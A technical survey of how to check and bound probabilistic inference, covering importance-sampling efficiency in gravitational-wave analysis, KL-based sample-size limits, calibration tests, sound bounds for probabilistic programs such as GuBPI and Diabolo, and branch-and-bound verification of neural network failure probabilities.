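Suppose that a network gives the patient with a positive test a 25% probability of having the condition. The joint probabilities are 0.009 for "condition" and 0.0495 for "healthy," so a draw of "condition" has weight 0.009/0.25 = 0.036 and a draw of "healthy" has weight 0.0495/0.75 = 0.066. Say that four draws yield one "condition" and three "healthy":

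- The weights add up to 0.036 + 3 · 0.066 = 0.234.
- The estimated evidence probability is 0.234/4 = 0.0585.
- The corrected probability of the condition is 0.036/0.234 ≈ 0.154.
- The effective sample size is 0.234² / (0.036² + 3 · 0.066²) ≈ 3.8.

Both estimates are exact because the draws happened to match the network's proportions. With two draws of each kind, the corrected probability would have been 35%. The sample efficiency ε is n_eff/n, here 95%. The standard error of the log evidence is approximately √((1 − ε)/(nε)), or 0.11.

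### Efficiency on real signals

In 2022, Dax and colleagues analyzed 42 black-hole mergers, using 100,000 draws for each merger. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with a more detailed one, so a typical event still had thousands of effective samples. Analyzing an event took less than an hour with the first model and about ten hours with the second. Conventional sampling with the second model would have taken months.

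For an event called GW151012, the correction brought the network's distributions for single parameters closer to those of a long Markov chain run. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.009 to 0.0007.

Low efficiency is a useful warning. It was about 0.001% for a stretch of data with a burst of detector noise and no signal, and 0.006% for data that Dax and colleagues built to fool the network. It was at most 0.4% for the real event GW200129, which overlapped with a noise burst and may be poorly described by both models of the waves.

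A network that handles more situations is usually less efficient in each. Dax, Green and colleagues (2024) report in *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* that average efficiency in a test fell from 57% to 25% when one network had to cover the changing noise of a whole observing run. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, trained a single network for 17 combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Its median efficiency on 48 real events was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for an older design built for one fixed setup.

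Loud signals are the hardest because their posteriors are narrow. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (Spadaro, Gair and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on simulated signals for LISA, a planned space detector. As the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 87 to 500 to 1,000, the efficiency fell from 50% to 12% to 0.05%, at which point 20,000 draws gave an effective sample size of only 10.

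Small errors in width compound across parameters. If the posterior and the network's output are both Gaussian and the output is twice as wide as the posterior, the efficiency is 66% for one parameter but only about 1% for 11 independent ones. Even so, the network's output for the loudest signal narrowed the range of possible parameters by a factor of about 10¹³, which makes it a good starting point for a conventional sampler.

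The speed makes new checks possible. Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, added six parameters for departures from Einstein's theory. Their analysis of GW150914, the first merger detected, took 38 minutes instead of the 177 hours needed on the conventional setup, and it showed a mild departure. To find out whether noise could explain it, they analyzed 1,000 simulated signals that obeyed the theory, and about 11.5% showed a departure at least as large. At 177 hours each, these analyses would have taken 20 years of computing.

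### How many draws are enough

Su and colleagues state the guarantee with its condition: if the network covers the whole posterior, the weighted estimates converge to the true values as the number of draws grows. This is an asymptotic guarantee. How quickly the estimates converge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior p from the network's distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = average of log(p/q) over draws from p

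KL(p‖q) is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The order matters because KL(q‖p) averages over draws from q instead of p. For the medical network above, KL(p‖q) is 0.027 and KL(q‖p) is 0.031.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about e^KL(p‖q) draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that log(p/q) stays close to its average. For 100 coins that each land heads 70% of the time, and a proposal that treats them as fair, the divergence is 0.082 nats per coin, or 8.2 in total, so the threshold is about 3,700 draws. For 1,000 such coins, it is more than 10³⁵. If a network's error per inferred parameter stays the same, the number of draws needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

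The theorem locates the threshold but gives loose error bounds. With e^(KL + t) draws, one term in the bound on the average error is e^(−t/4), so reducing that term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times the threshold number of draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between their two conditions by giving a single condition that is necessary and sufficient.

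*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that efficiency measures a different distance, the chi-squared divergence. With enough draws, the efficiency approaches 1/(1 + χ²), which is at most e^(−KL(p‖q)). An efficiency of 10.9% therefore implies a KL divergence of at most 2.2 nats, if the draws cover the posterior.

The KL divergence can be small even when χ² is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the KL divergence is finite but the mean squared error of the estimate is infinite. This also happens when a Gaussian proposal has only 70% of the posterior's width. The KL divergence is then 0.16 nats, but χ² is infinite and the efficiency tends to zero as the number of draws grows. A proposal twice as wide as the posterior doesn't have this problem, so it is much safer for the network to be too uncertain than too confident.

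### What the weights can miss

In the four-draw example, all four draws are "healthy" 32% of the time. The weights are then equal, the efficiency is 100%, the standard error is zero, and the corrected probability of the condition is zero.

More draws soon fix this for a network that gives the condition a probability of 25%, but not for one that gives it 0.1%. With 100 draws from the second network, there is a 90% chance that none is "condition," and then the efficiency is again perfect even though the estimate is wrong. If one of 1,000 draws is "condition," it has weight 9 while the others have weight 0.05, so the estimate is right but the efficiency drops to 4%.

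Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example of the same failure. The proposal is uniform over N points, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until a draw hits that point, every weight is identical. With a million points, a sample of 10,000 draws misses it 99% of the time.

They also proved that a common test, which stops when the estimated variance of the result is small, is "fundamentally flawed." For any tolerance, the test will probably pass by some fixed number of draws, whatever the problem, but some problems need far more draws for an accurate result. In the proof, that number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result matters in principle more than in practice. They suspected, without proof, that normalized measures such as the effective sample size have the same weakness, because any check computed from the draws depends on where the draws landed.

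Dax and colleagues argue that DINGO is well protected because its training minimizes KL(p‖q), which is infinite if the network gives zero density to any part of the posterior. They even say this ensures that secondary peaks are not missed. That seems too strong, because a density can be positive but so low that no draw is likely to land there. Suppose a separate peak holds 1% of the posterior, and the network's density there is too low by a factor of e²⁰, about 500 million. That error adds only 0.2 nats to the divergence for that event, but 100,000 draws would almost certainly miss the peak.

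The paper's supplement is more cautious. It says that DINGO occasionally gives too little density to parts of the parameter space, and that a small sample may then underestimate both the evidence and its error. It recommends checking whether the evidence estimate stabilizes as the sample grows, and the estimate for GW200129 did not stabilize.

### Why a good training score is not enough

The average of −log q(θ|d) on fresh simulations is easy to measure. It equals the average KL(p‖q) plus the average entropy of the true posteriors, which measures how spread out they are. This entropy is unknown, so a score of 5 could come from a perfect network on a problem with broad posteriors or a bad network on a problem with narrow ones. The training loss of diffusion models contains a similar unknown constant.

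Variational inference fits q to a single observation instead, by maximizing the average log weight over draws from q. This is a lower bound on the log evidence, because

log evidence = (average log weight under q) + KL(q‖p)

and the divergence is never negative. For the medical network the average is 0.25 · ln 0.036 + 0.75 · ln 0.066 = −2.870, which proves that the evidence probability is at least e^(−2.870) = 0.0567. The true value is 0.0585.

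We can't determine how accurate q is from the lower bound alone, because the gap between the bound and the log evidence is unknown. If we had an upper limit U on the log evidence, KL(q‖p) would be at most U minus the lower bound, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance would be at most √(KL/2). With the exact log evidence as U, the gap here is 0.031, which guarantees a distance below 0.125. The actual distance is 0.096.

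Without an upper bound, a missed peak is easy to overlook. If q perfectly matches one of two equally likely, separate peaks and ignores the other, the lower bound falls short by only ln 2, or 0.69. The log evidence for GW150914 is about −15,832, so a lower bound of −15,832.7 would not reveal that half of the posterior is missing.

### Calibration tests

Another approach is to test the network on simulated data, where the true parameters are known. If its 90% regions contain them less than 90% of the time, the network is overconfident. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran this test at 90% and other levels for neural posterior estimation and several alternatives, on seven problems ranging from a toy example to gravitational waves. They found that every method could be overconfident, but that averaging several networks helped.

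They argued that scientists should prefer methods that err toward wide regions, because wrongly excluding the truth does more harm than failing to exclude something false. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to this argument and calls perfect approximations unfeasible.

Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a closely related test. It repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, samples from the computed posterior, and records where the true value ranks among the samples. If the posteriors are exact, every rank is equally likely.

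A method can pass such a test even if its posteriors are wrong. Hermans and colleagues point out that a method passes if it ignores the data and always returns the prior. In the medical example, this method would give every patient a 1% probability of having the condition. It is calibrated, because 1% of simulated patients have the condition, but its answer is wrong for everyone who tests positive.

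The tests also average over many signals, so they can miss rare failures. Spadaro and colleagues' network passed a calibration test on 1,000 simulated signals, although the efficiency was below 1% for about ten of them. If the 90% regions had missed the true values for all ten, the measured coverage would have fallen by about one percentage point, which is about the size of the test's random error.

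Calibration tests, however, can detect errors that the weights cannot. The weights correct the network toward the likelihood in the program, which was slightly wrong for years. According to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), five standard inference programs shared an error in how they allowed for the smoothing of the data at the ends of each segment. The error made the posteriors too narrow, and calibration tests confirmed both the error and the fix. Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference with finite time series II*, traced the bias to a correction factor conventional in the field.

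The effect was small. In one analysis in *GWTC-4.0* (2026), the correction increased the standard deviations by 7%. But Kofler and colleagues note that the 2022 DINGO study had also mishandled this factor, so comparing results between programs would not have revealed the problem. The astronomers used importance weighting to correct many of the old results, reweighting them with the correct likelihood.

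### Bracketing the evidence on simulated data

Another advantage of simulated data is that the parameters that produced them are an exact draw from the posterior. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) used this in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* to get the missing upper limit.

In the simplest version, we average the log weight twice, once over draws from q and once over draws from the posterior p. The first average is the variational lower bound on the log evidence. The second equals the log evidence plus KL(p‖q), so it is an upper bound. For the medical network, the upper bound is (2/13) · ln 0.036 + (11/13) · ln 0.066 = −2.811, so the probability of the evidence lies between e^(−2.870) = 0.0567 and e^(−2.811) = 0.0601. The two log bounds differ by exactly KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q), which measures the error in both directions.

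This reveals the error in the network that gave the condition a probability of only 0.1%. About 15% of the simulated patients with a positive test have the condition, and each has a weight of 9. The bounds are 0.050 and 0.110, which indicate a problem that 100 draws from the network itself would most likely not have revealed.

The full method uses annealed importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo to move from an easy distribution to the posterior through many intermediate ones. It then runs the same steps in reverse from the exact draw. More intermediate steps bring the bounds closer together.

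These bounds are not sound, because each run is random. The forward run gives an estimate of the evidence that is right on average and never negative, so the estimate is 20 or more times the true value at most 5% of the time. The reverse run estimates one divided by the evidence, with the same guarantee. A larger limitation is that a real signal comes with no exact draw, so the bracket only shows how well a method works on similar simulated signals. Applying that result to the real signal assumes that the simulations resemble it.

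### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo for language models

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to text. The method multiplies the language model's probability of each text by a score for the finished text, such as 1 if it contains something undesirable and 0 if it doesn't. With this score, the normalizing constant is the probability that the model produces undesirable text, and the posterior is the distribution of such texts.

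The score is known only at the end, but the sampler has to choose words from the start. A twist function helps by estimating the expected final score from the text so far. Ctrl-G gets the same quantity from a hidden Markov model, whereas Zhao and colleagues train a neural network for it. Sequential Monte Carlo then uses the twists to weight the unfinished texts. At each step, a text's weight is

(language model's probability of the token / proposal's probability of it) × (new twist / previous twist)

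The twists cancel between steps and the true score replaces the last twist, so the estimate of the normalizing constant is correct on average no matter how bad the twists are.

The earlier example with two equally probable next words shows this. Continuations of the first word meet the condition 80% of the time and continuations of the second 20%, but poor estimates lead the sampler to choose the first word only 20% of the time. If the language model writes the rest, a successful text has a total weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when it starts with the first word and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when it starts with the second. The average weight is 0.2 · 0.8 · 2.5 + 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.625 = 0.5, the true probability of meeting the condition, and texts that start with the first word contribute 80% of it, which is the correct share.

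Bad twists still make the weights uneven, so more texts are needed. If the proposal is the language model itself, KL(p‖q) for an event of probability P is ln(1/P), so the threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis is 1/P draws, the same as for forward sampling. Good twists lower the divergence, so fewer draws are needed. Dang and colleagues later applied a correction of this kind to text guided by a hidden Markov model.

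Zhao and colleagues also compute upper and lower bounds on the log of the normalizing constant. The difference between the bounds is at least as large as the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's texts and the target. They propose using it to test whether other methods, including reinforcement learning, leave out whole groups of valid texts. The upper bound again needs an exact draw from the target. When the task is to fill in the missing middle of a text, getting one takes no extra work, because the language model can write a complete text, and the middle is then an exact draw given the rest. When the target is undesirable behavior that appears in one text in a million, rejection sampling needs about a million texts to find one.

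## GuBPI and its successors: guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) introduced GuBPI (pronounced "guppy"), which analyzes the code of a probabilistic program and computes sound lower and upper bounds on the posterior. GuBPI does not sample, so it avoids two problems with bidirectional Monte Carlo: the need for an exact posterior draw, which is not available for real data, and bounds that can fail by chance.

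### Models written as code

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values and condition on data with an "observe" instruction. Each run starts with a weight of 1, and "observe" multiplies the weight by the probability or density of the data. The average weight over all possible runs is the evidence probability. The posterior probability of a result is the part of that average from runs that return it, divided by the whole average.

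The usual test case is a lost pedestrian, somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home on a long road. They repeatedly walk a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until they reach home. Their step counter, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 km, then shows that they walked 1.1 km in total. The task is to infer how far from home they started.

```
start = 3 · uniform(0, 1)
position = start
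distance = 0
while position > 0:
    step = uniform(0, 1)
    with probability 1/2:  position = position + step
    otherwise:             position = position − step
    distance = distance + step
observe 1.1 from Normal(distance, 0.1)
return start
```

In one possible run, the pedestrian starts 0.3 km from home, walks 0.2 km away and then 0.7 km back, which takes them past the house. The total distance walked is 0.9 km, which is two standard deviations from the mean of the normal distribution, so the run's weight is the density at that point, 0.54. A run of exactly 1.1 km has a weight of 3.99.

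Exact methods fail on this program for two reasons. First, its draws are continuous, so the long sum becomes an integral, which may have no closed form. Second, the loop has no fixed number of rounds, so there are infinitely many such integrals, with more and more variables. A common workaround is to stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds. According to *noDice* (2026), the exact systems Dice and PSI can only approximate unbounded loops in this way, although a 2024 extension of Dice handles some of them exactly. Stopping early changes the model. In one of PSI's examples, a limit of 10 rounds creates a spike at 10 that the original program does not have. *Probabilistic Programming Meets Automata Theory* (2025) performs exact inference with weighted automata, but leaves certain continuous distributions to future work.

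### Running a program on intervals

GuBPI replaces each random number with a range of numbers:

1. **Explore the paths.** GuBPI treats each draw as an unknown number between 0 and 1. It follows both branches of every "if" and records the conditions that lead to each path. A formula converts the uniform draws into draws from other distributions.
2. **Split the draws.** It divides the range of each draw into intervals. One interval per draw makes a box, and the product of the intervals' widths is the probability that the draws land in that box.
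3. **Run the program on each box.** Interval arithmetic replaces ordinary arithmetic, so [0.1, 0.2] + [0.5, 0.7] = [0.6, 0.9]. This gives one interval that contains every possible result and another that contains every possible weight.
4. **Add up the boxes.** For the lower bound on an event, GuBPI takes the boxes whose results all belong to the event and adds up their probabilities times their smallest weights. For the upper bound, it takes every box that might produce the event and uses the largest weights.
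5. **Normalize.** The same sums over all results give bounds on the evidence probability, and division gives bounds on the posterior.

As a small example, suppose a program draws a coin's probability of heads, x, uniformly between 0 and 1, then observes one toss that lands heads. Each run has weight x. Integrating x from 1/2 to 1 gives 3/8, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, so the exact probability that x is above 1/2, given the toss, is (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4.

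With two intervals, each box has probability 1/2. The weight is between 0 and 0.5 in the lower box and between 0.5 and 1 in the upper one. The upper box therefore contributes between 0.25 and 0.5, and the total is between 0.25 and 0.75. The posterior probability of the upper box is at least 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and at most 0.5/0.25 = 2, but this upper bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

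With four intervals, the two boxes above 1/2 contribute between 0.3125 and 0.4375, and the total is between 0.375 and 0.625. Division now gives limits of 0.5 and 1.17. These are wider than necessary because the weight above 1/2 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the division uses a small value for it in one and a large value in the other. If A is the weight above 1/2 and B is the weight below it, which is between 0.0625 and 0.1875, then the posterior is A/(A + B). It is therefore at least 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625 and at most 0.4375/0.5 = 0.875. With n intervals, for even n, these limits are 0.75 ± 1/(2n), so 100 intervals give 0.745 and 0.755.

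Loops need extra handling because they can produce infinitely many paths. When a path reaches a depth limit, GuBPI replaces the rest of the loop with two intervals derived from the code, one for its result and one for its weight. For the pedestrian, it can derive only that the remaining walk adds between 0 and infinitely many kilometers. This bound is still informative because of the observation at the end. If the pedestrian has already walked 2 km, the run's final weight is at most about 10⁻¹⁷, however the walk continues. A run that is still below 1 km after ten steps could end with a weight of 3.99, but the probability that ten random steps add up to less than 1 km is 1/10!, or about one in 3.6 million.

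### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorems apply to every program in GuBPI's language. The lower bound is valid for any collection of boxes that do not overlap, even if they leave gaps. The upper bound is valid for any collection that covers all possible draws, except perhaps a set of probability zero, even if boxes overlap.

The completeness theorem concerns tightness. For every ε above zero, some collection of boxes gives upper and lower bounds within ε of the true value before normalization, under these conditions:

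- The program ends with probability 1.
- Each drawn value appears at most once in each "if" condition, each weight and the returned result.
- The basic operations are continuous except for jumps at the edges of boxes, and boxes can approximate the set of inputs that lead to any given interval of outputs.

The second condition is necessary because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. The value of s − s is always 0, but if s is between 0.4 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives [−0.1, 0.1]. Smaller intervals narrow this range, but it always contains both positive and negative numbers, so GuBPI can never determine which branch of "if s − s ≤ 0" the program takes.

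The theorem does not give the number of boxes needed for a given accuracy. For upper bounds the number may be infinite, because when the weight has no upper limit, any finite collection of boxes includes at least one with an infinite upper bound. Tightness is therefore only an asymptotic guarantee, like the convergence of a Markov chain. But every finite run of GuBPI also provides a bound on its error, unlike a finite run of a Markov chain.

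Some programs have no posterior to bound. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes a program that draws a variance X from a gamma distribution and then observes the value 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance X. Each run is weighted by the density at 0, which is proportional to 1/√X and grows without limit as X approaches 0, so the average weight is infinite if the gamma distribution's shape parameter is 0.5 or less. The paper traces the problem to observing a single exact value. Changing a density at one point does not change the distribution it describes, so the code alone does not determine the posterior.

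### The error in Pyro's output

Beutner and colleagues ran two standard samplers on the pedestrian program, importance sampling in the programming system Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a Markov chain method that uses gradients) in Pyro. The two histograms clearly disagreed, and nothing in the output showed which one to trust.

GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds on the histogram. Pyro's output violated these bounds, so it was wrong. The error likely came from the assumption mentioned earlier about the number of draws, so a longer run would probably not have fixed it. Anglican's output stayed within the bounds, so it is plausible but not proven correct.

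Simulation-based calibration was much slower than GuBPI at checking the sampler. It ran for 32 hours without a clear result because successive samples were too similar, and correcting for this would have taken more than 300 hours. On a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, where Pyro's sampler found only one of the two peaks, GuBPI took 39 seconds and calibration took an hour. In two dimensions GuBPI was slower, taking four hours compared with an hour and a half for calibration.

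Another way to avoid such errors is to prove that the sampler is correct. Zaiser and colleagues point to Zar, a 2023 system that turns discrete programs with loops into samplers and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The samplers' draws are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the remaining error.

### Tightness and speed

On small discrete programs that PSI can solve exactly, GuBPI gave the same answers but took between 0.2 and 2 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds or less for PSI, so exact methods are the better choice where they work.

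Beutner and colleagues also compared GuBPI with a 2013 tool on 18 questions about programs without observations. GuBPI took between 0.2 seconds and about two minutes per question, and 14 of its 18 intervals were at most 0.0002 wide. For the hardest question, it gave bounds of 0.87 and 0.97, while the older tool gave 0.44 and 3.10. Some of the two tools' intervals did not overlap, so at least one tool was wrong. The results of a simulation with a million samples were consistent with GuBPI's.

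As with ApproxMC, the proof for GuBPI covers the method but not the code that implements it, and the code later turned out to have a bug. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, tested GuBPI on a program that has no observations and ends with probability 1. The average weight of such a program is exactly 1, but GuBPI gave an upper bound of 0.6981. It had probably skipped some valid runs, and its developers have since fixed the bug.

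GuBPI took between 21 and 192 seconds on six programs with unbounded loops. It spent most of this time following paths through the loops, and the two later methods reduce that work in different ways.

### Discrete programs: bounding what remains in the loop

If a program has only discrete variables, its distribution after a few rounds is a finite list of probabilities, so intervals are unnecessary. Zaiser and colleagues use this in a tool called Diabolo, which they illustrate with a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel. The puzzle is to find the average number of throws of a fair die needed to get a 6, given that every throw was even. The answer is 1.5, because a long series of throws is more likely to include an odd number, so the condition favors short ones. Most people answer 3, which would be correct if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

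Diabolo's first method follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds. After two throws, the possibilities are:

- An odd number has appeared: 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.
- The first throw was a 6: 1/6.
- The first throw was a 2 or a 4, and the second was a 6: 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/18.
- The throwing continues: 1/9.

The last 1/9 is the residual mass. It might all end in success or all in failure, so the evidence probability is between 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 and 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. The posterior probability that one throw was enough is therefore at least (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2. The upper limit after two throws is (1/6 + 1/9)/(2/9) = 1.25, which is not useful because it is above 1. After ten throws the residual mass is 1/59,049, and the limits are 0.66663 and 0.66675, close to the true value of 2/3.

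This method works for every program in Diabolo's language, and the bounds converge if the program ends with probability 1. For this puzzle, GuBPI took 156 seconds and Diabolo took 0.0008 seconds to produce the same bounds. But the method cannot give an upper limit on the average number of throws, because it does not limit how many throws there are in the runs that make up the residual mass.

The second method solves this by showing that long runs become exponentially less likely. For example, a loop might flip a fair coin until it lands tails and add 1 to X for each heads. We look for a function ν(n) that is at least as large as the starting distribution and shrinks everywhere by some factor c < 1 each round. Then the amount that leaves the loop also shrinks by at least this factor each round, so the total is at most the first round's amount times 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c).

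Try ν(n) = αⁿ. Since ν(0) = 1, it covers the starting value X = 0. In each round, half of ν stays in the loop and moves up by one, which gives ½αⁿ⁻¹. This is at most cαⁿ if cα ≥ ½, so α = 3/4 and c = 2/3 will do. The other half leaves the loop, so

P(X = n) ≤ ½ · (3/4)ⁿ / (1 − 2/3) = 1.5 · (3/4)ⁿ

The true probability is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, so this bound is loose, but it proves that the average of X, which is actually 1, is at most 18. The best choice of α lowers this limit to 11.1. If Diabolo follows the first 50 rounds exactly and uses a bound of this kind only for the rest, the limit falls to 1.000037.

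Diabolo finds such functions automatically by turning the conditions into polynomial inequalities and giving them to a numerical solver. It then checks the solution in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in the solver cannot produce a false bound. Zaiser and colleagues tested Diabolo on 43 programs with loops. It found a bound for 37, in at most 3 seconds each. No bound of this form exists for five others, and Diabolo ran out of time on the remaining one.

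Tight bounds take longer to compute, and some programs do not get them:

| Program | True average | Bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die puzzle | 1.5 | 1.499 to 1.501 | 0.15 s |
| Collecting five different coupons | 11.41 | 11.41 to 11.56 | 48 s |
| Biased random walk, one dimension | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 | 1.5 s |
| Biased random walk, two dimensions | unknown | 7.394 to 100.4 | 80 s |
| Biased random walk, three dimensions | unknown | 9.443 to 685,000 | 290 s |

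Diabolo's language is much narrower than GuBPI's. Variables must be non-negative integers, and programs cannot draw from continuous distributions or observe values from them. The bounds also don't capture how two large variables depend on each other. One example program raises two counters together and then lowers them together until both are 0. The best bound Diabolo can find still allows large final values, with probabilities that shrink only exponentially as the values grow.

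### Continuous programs: solving for a polynomial

Wang and colleagues keep continuous variables but avoid following paths. Their method looks for a function h that bounds the average final weight of a run from any state at the start of a round. If h equals the run's weight when the loop ends and never increases on average from one round to the next, its value at the start is an upper bound on the average final weight. If h instead never decreases on average, its value at the start is a lower bound. Both bounds hold for every such h that is bounded, provided the program ends with probability 1 and makes a single observation, at the end, with bounded weight.

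Observations inside the loop need more care. Take a loop that ends with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise multiplies the weight by 1.1. Every round is the same, so h is a single number, and the condition for an upper bound is

½ + ½ · 1.1 · h ≤ h

This holds for h ≥ 1.11, and 1.11 is the true average weight. If the factor is 3 instead of 1.1, the average weight is infinite, because the weight triples in each round while the probability of continuing only halves. But the condition becomes ½ + 1.5h ≤ h, which h = −1 satisfies even though it is not an upper bound. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the probability of still being in the loop to fall faster than the weight can grow. It also limits how much the variables can change in one step. Models of how species evolve need observations of this kind, and GuBPI cannot handle them.

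For the pedestrian, the state is the position and the distance walked so far, and h is a polynomial in these two variables. Polynomials approximate well only over a limited range, so Wang and colleagues restrict both variables to between 0 and 5 km. In any run that leaves this range, the pedestrian has walked at least 5 km, so the run's weight is at most 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰. They also replace the normal density with polynomial pieces and add the approximation error to the bounds. Then they divide the possible starting points into 60 parts and use an optimization program to find the best polynomial for each part.

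With polynomials of degree 10, the polynomial method took 53 minutes, while GuBPI took 88 on the same problem. Its upper bounds were slightly looser than GuBPI's for starting points within 0.7 km of home, and its bounds were tighter elsewhere. On seven other programs, it was between 2 and 15 times as fast as GuBPI. For four of these, GuBPI gave only zero and infinity as bounds on the posterior, while the polynomial method gave useful bounds.

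The optimization program is the weak point because it works with rounded numbers. For starting points near 3 km, some upper bounds on the posterior came out below zero, which is impossible for a valid bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors can make their results unsound. Their bounds are therefore less certain in practice than Diabolo's, which pass a check in exact arithmetic.

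*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference from a program's final result to its whole run. For example, one could ask how likely it is that a system ever entered an unsafe state, given its sensor readings. The method also constructs proof certificates for its bounds automatically.

### Why these methods stay small

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of draws. With 100 intervals per draw, five draws make 10 billion boxes. GuBPI needs fewer boxes when a program's conditions and weights depend on sums of draws, such as the pedestrian's total distance, because it can then split the range of the sum instead of the range of every draw. But the mixture of Gaussians still took four hours in two dimensions, compared with 39 seconds in one.

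The number of paths also grows quickly. Each of the pedestrian's steps can go in two directions, so ten steps can follow up to 1,024 patterns. GuBPI could not list all the paths of one loop-free program in a reasonable time. The polynomial method avoids this problem, but its polynomials can have many more terms as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 10 has up to 66 terms in two variables and 184,756 in ten variables.

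None of the programs in these tests contains a trained neural network. In principle such a program could include one, with random inputs and a question about its output. Writing each neuron's threshold as an "if" would double the number of paths for each neuron, so 50 neurons could create about 10¹⁵ paths. GuBPI can avoid this by treating the threshold as a basic operation, since interval arithmetic handles the maximum of two numbers directly.

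Repeated values are harder to avoid. Each input affects the output through many neurons, and interval arithmetic treats these influences as if they were independent. If two neurons each pass on s and the output is their difference, the s − s problem returns. Treating the whole network as a single basic operation would solve this, but GuBPI would then need the exact range of the network's output over each box, which is itself hard to compute.

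## Branch and bound: bounding how often a neural network fails

Neural network verifiers specialize in the step that GuBPI lacks, bounding a whole network's output over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and bounds the output on each part, a strategy called branch and bound. Verifiers originally used this to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some region. The probabilistic version allows some failures. It assumes that the inputs follow a known distribution and computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output breaks the rule.

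There is no evidence to condition on, so forward sampling can already estimate this probability with a small absolute error. Branch and bound is meant to remove the remaining chance of error. Unlike the counting methods described earlier, it does not need binarized networks.

### Deciding one box at a time

A ReLU, the most common kind of neuron, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the one-neuron network

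f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

where x is uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that the network fails when f(x) exceeds 0.4. This happens when x is above 0.7, so the true failure probability is 0.3. Splitting at 0.5 and 0.75 gives three intervals:

| x | f(x) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | never fails |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | always fails |

The last interval contributes 0.25 to the failure probability, and the undecided one could add up to 0.25 more, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.5. If we split the undecided interval at 0.625, f is at most 0.25 in the left half, so no input there fails, and the bounds become 0.25 and 0.375. Two more splits narrow them to 0.281 and 0.313. Each split halves the gap between the bounds because only one interval at a time contains the boundary at 0.7.

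Interval arithmetic gives the exact range here because x appears only once. In larger networks, it treats repeated uses of the same value as independent, the s − s problem that also affects GuBPI. Linear bound propagation reduces this problem. For each neuron, it computes two linear functions of the network's inputs, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. When a later layer adds or subtracts neurons, terms with the same input can cancel.

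A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box is linear there, so linear bounds represent it exactly. If its input s can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU(s) lies between the lines s/2 and (s + 1)/2. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(s) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between −1 and 1, while the two lines bound it between −½ and ½. In a smaller box where s is always positive, linear bounds give exactly 0, but interval arithmetic still gives a range around 0. CROWN is a widely used method for computing linear bounds.

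### Splitting the inputs

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turned this procedure into a program called PV:

1. Start with one box that contains all inputs, and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the failure probability.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
3. Use CROWN to bound the output on each of them. If a box always fails, add its probability to the lower bound. If it never fails, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
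4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, then return to step 2.

The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops, because the boxes do not overlap and each counts only after CROWN has proved that the network fails everywhere in it or nowhere in it. The bounds converge to the true probability if the output has zero probability of landing exactly on the threshold and the program keeps cutting along every input. The rule for choosing cuts that worked best in the tests does not guarantee that the program will keep cutting along every input. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it was about as fast. The proofs don't cover rounding errors.

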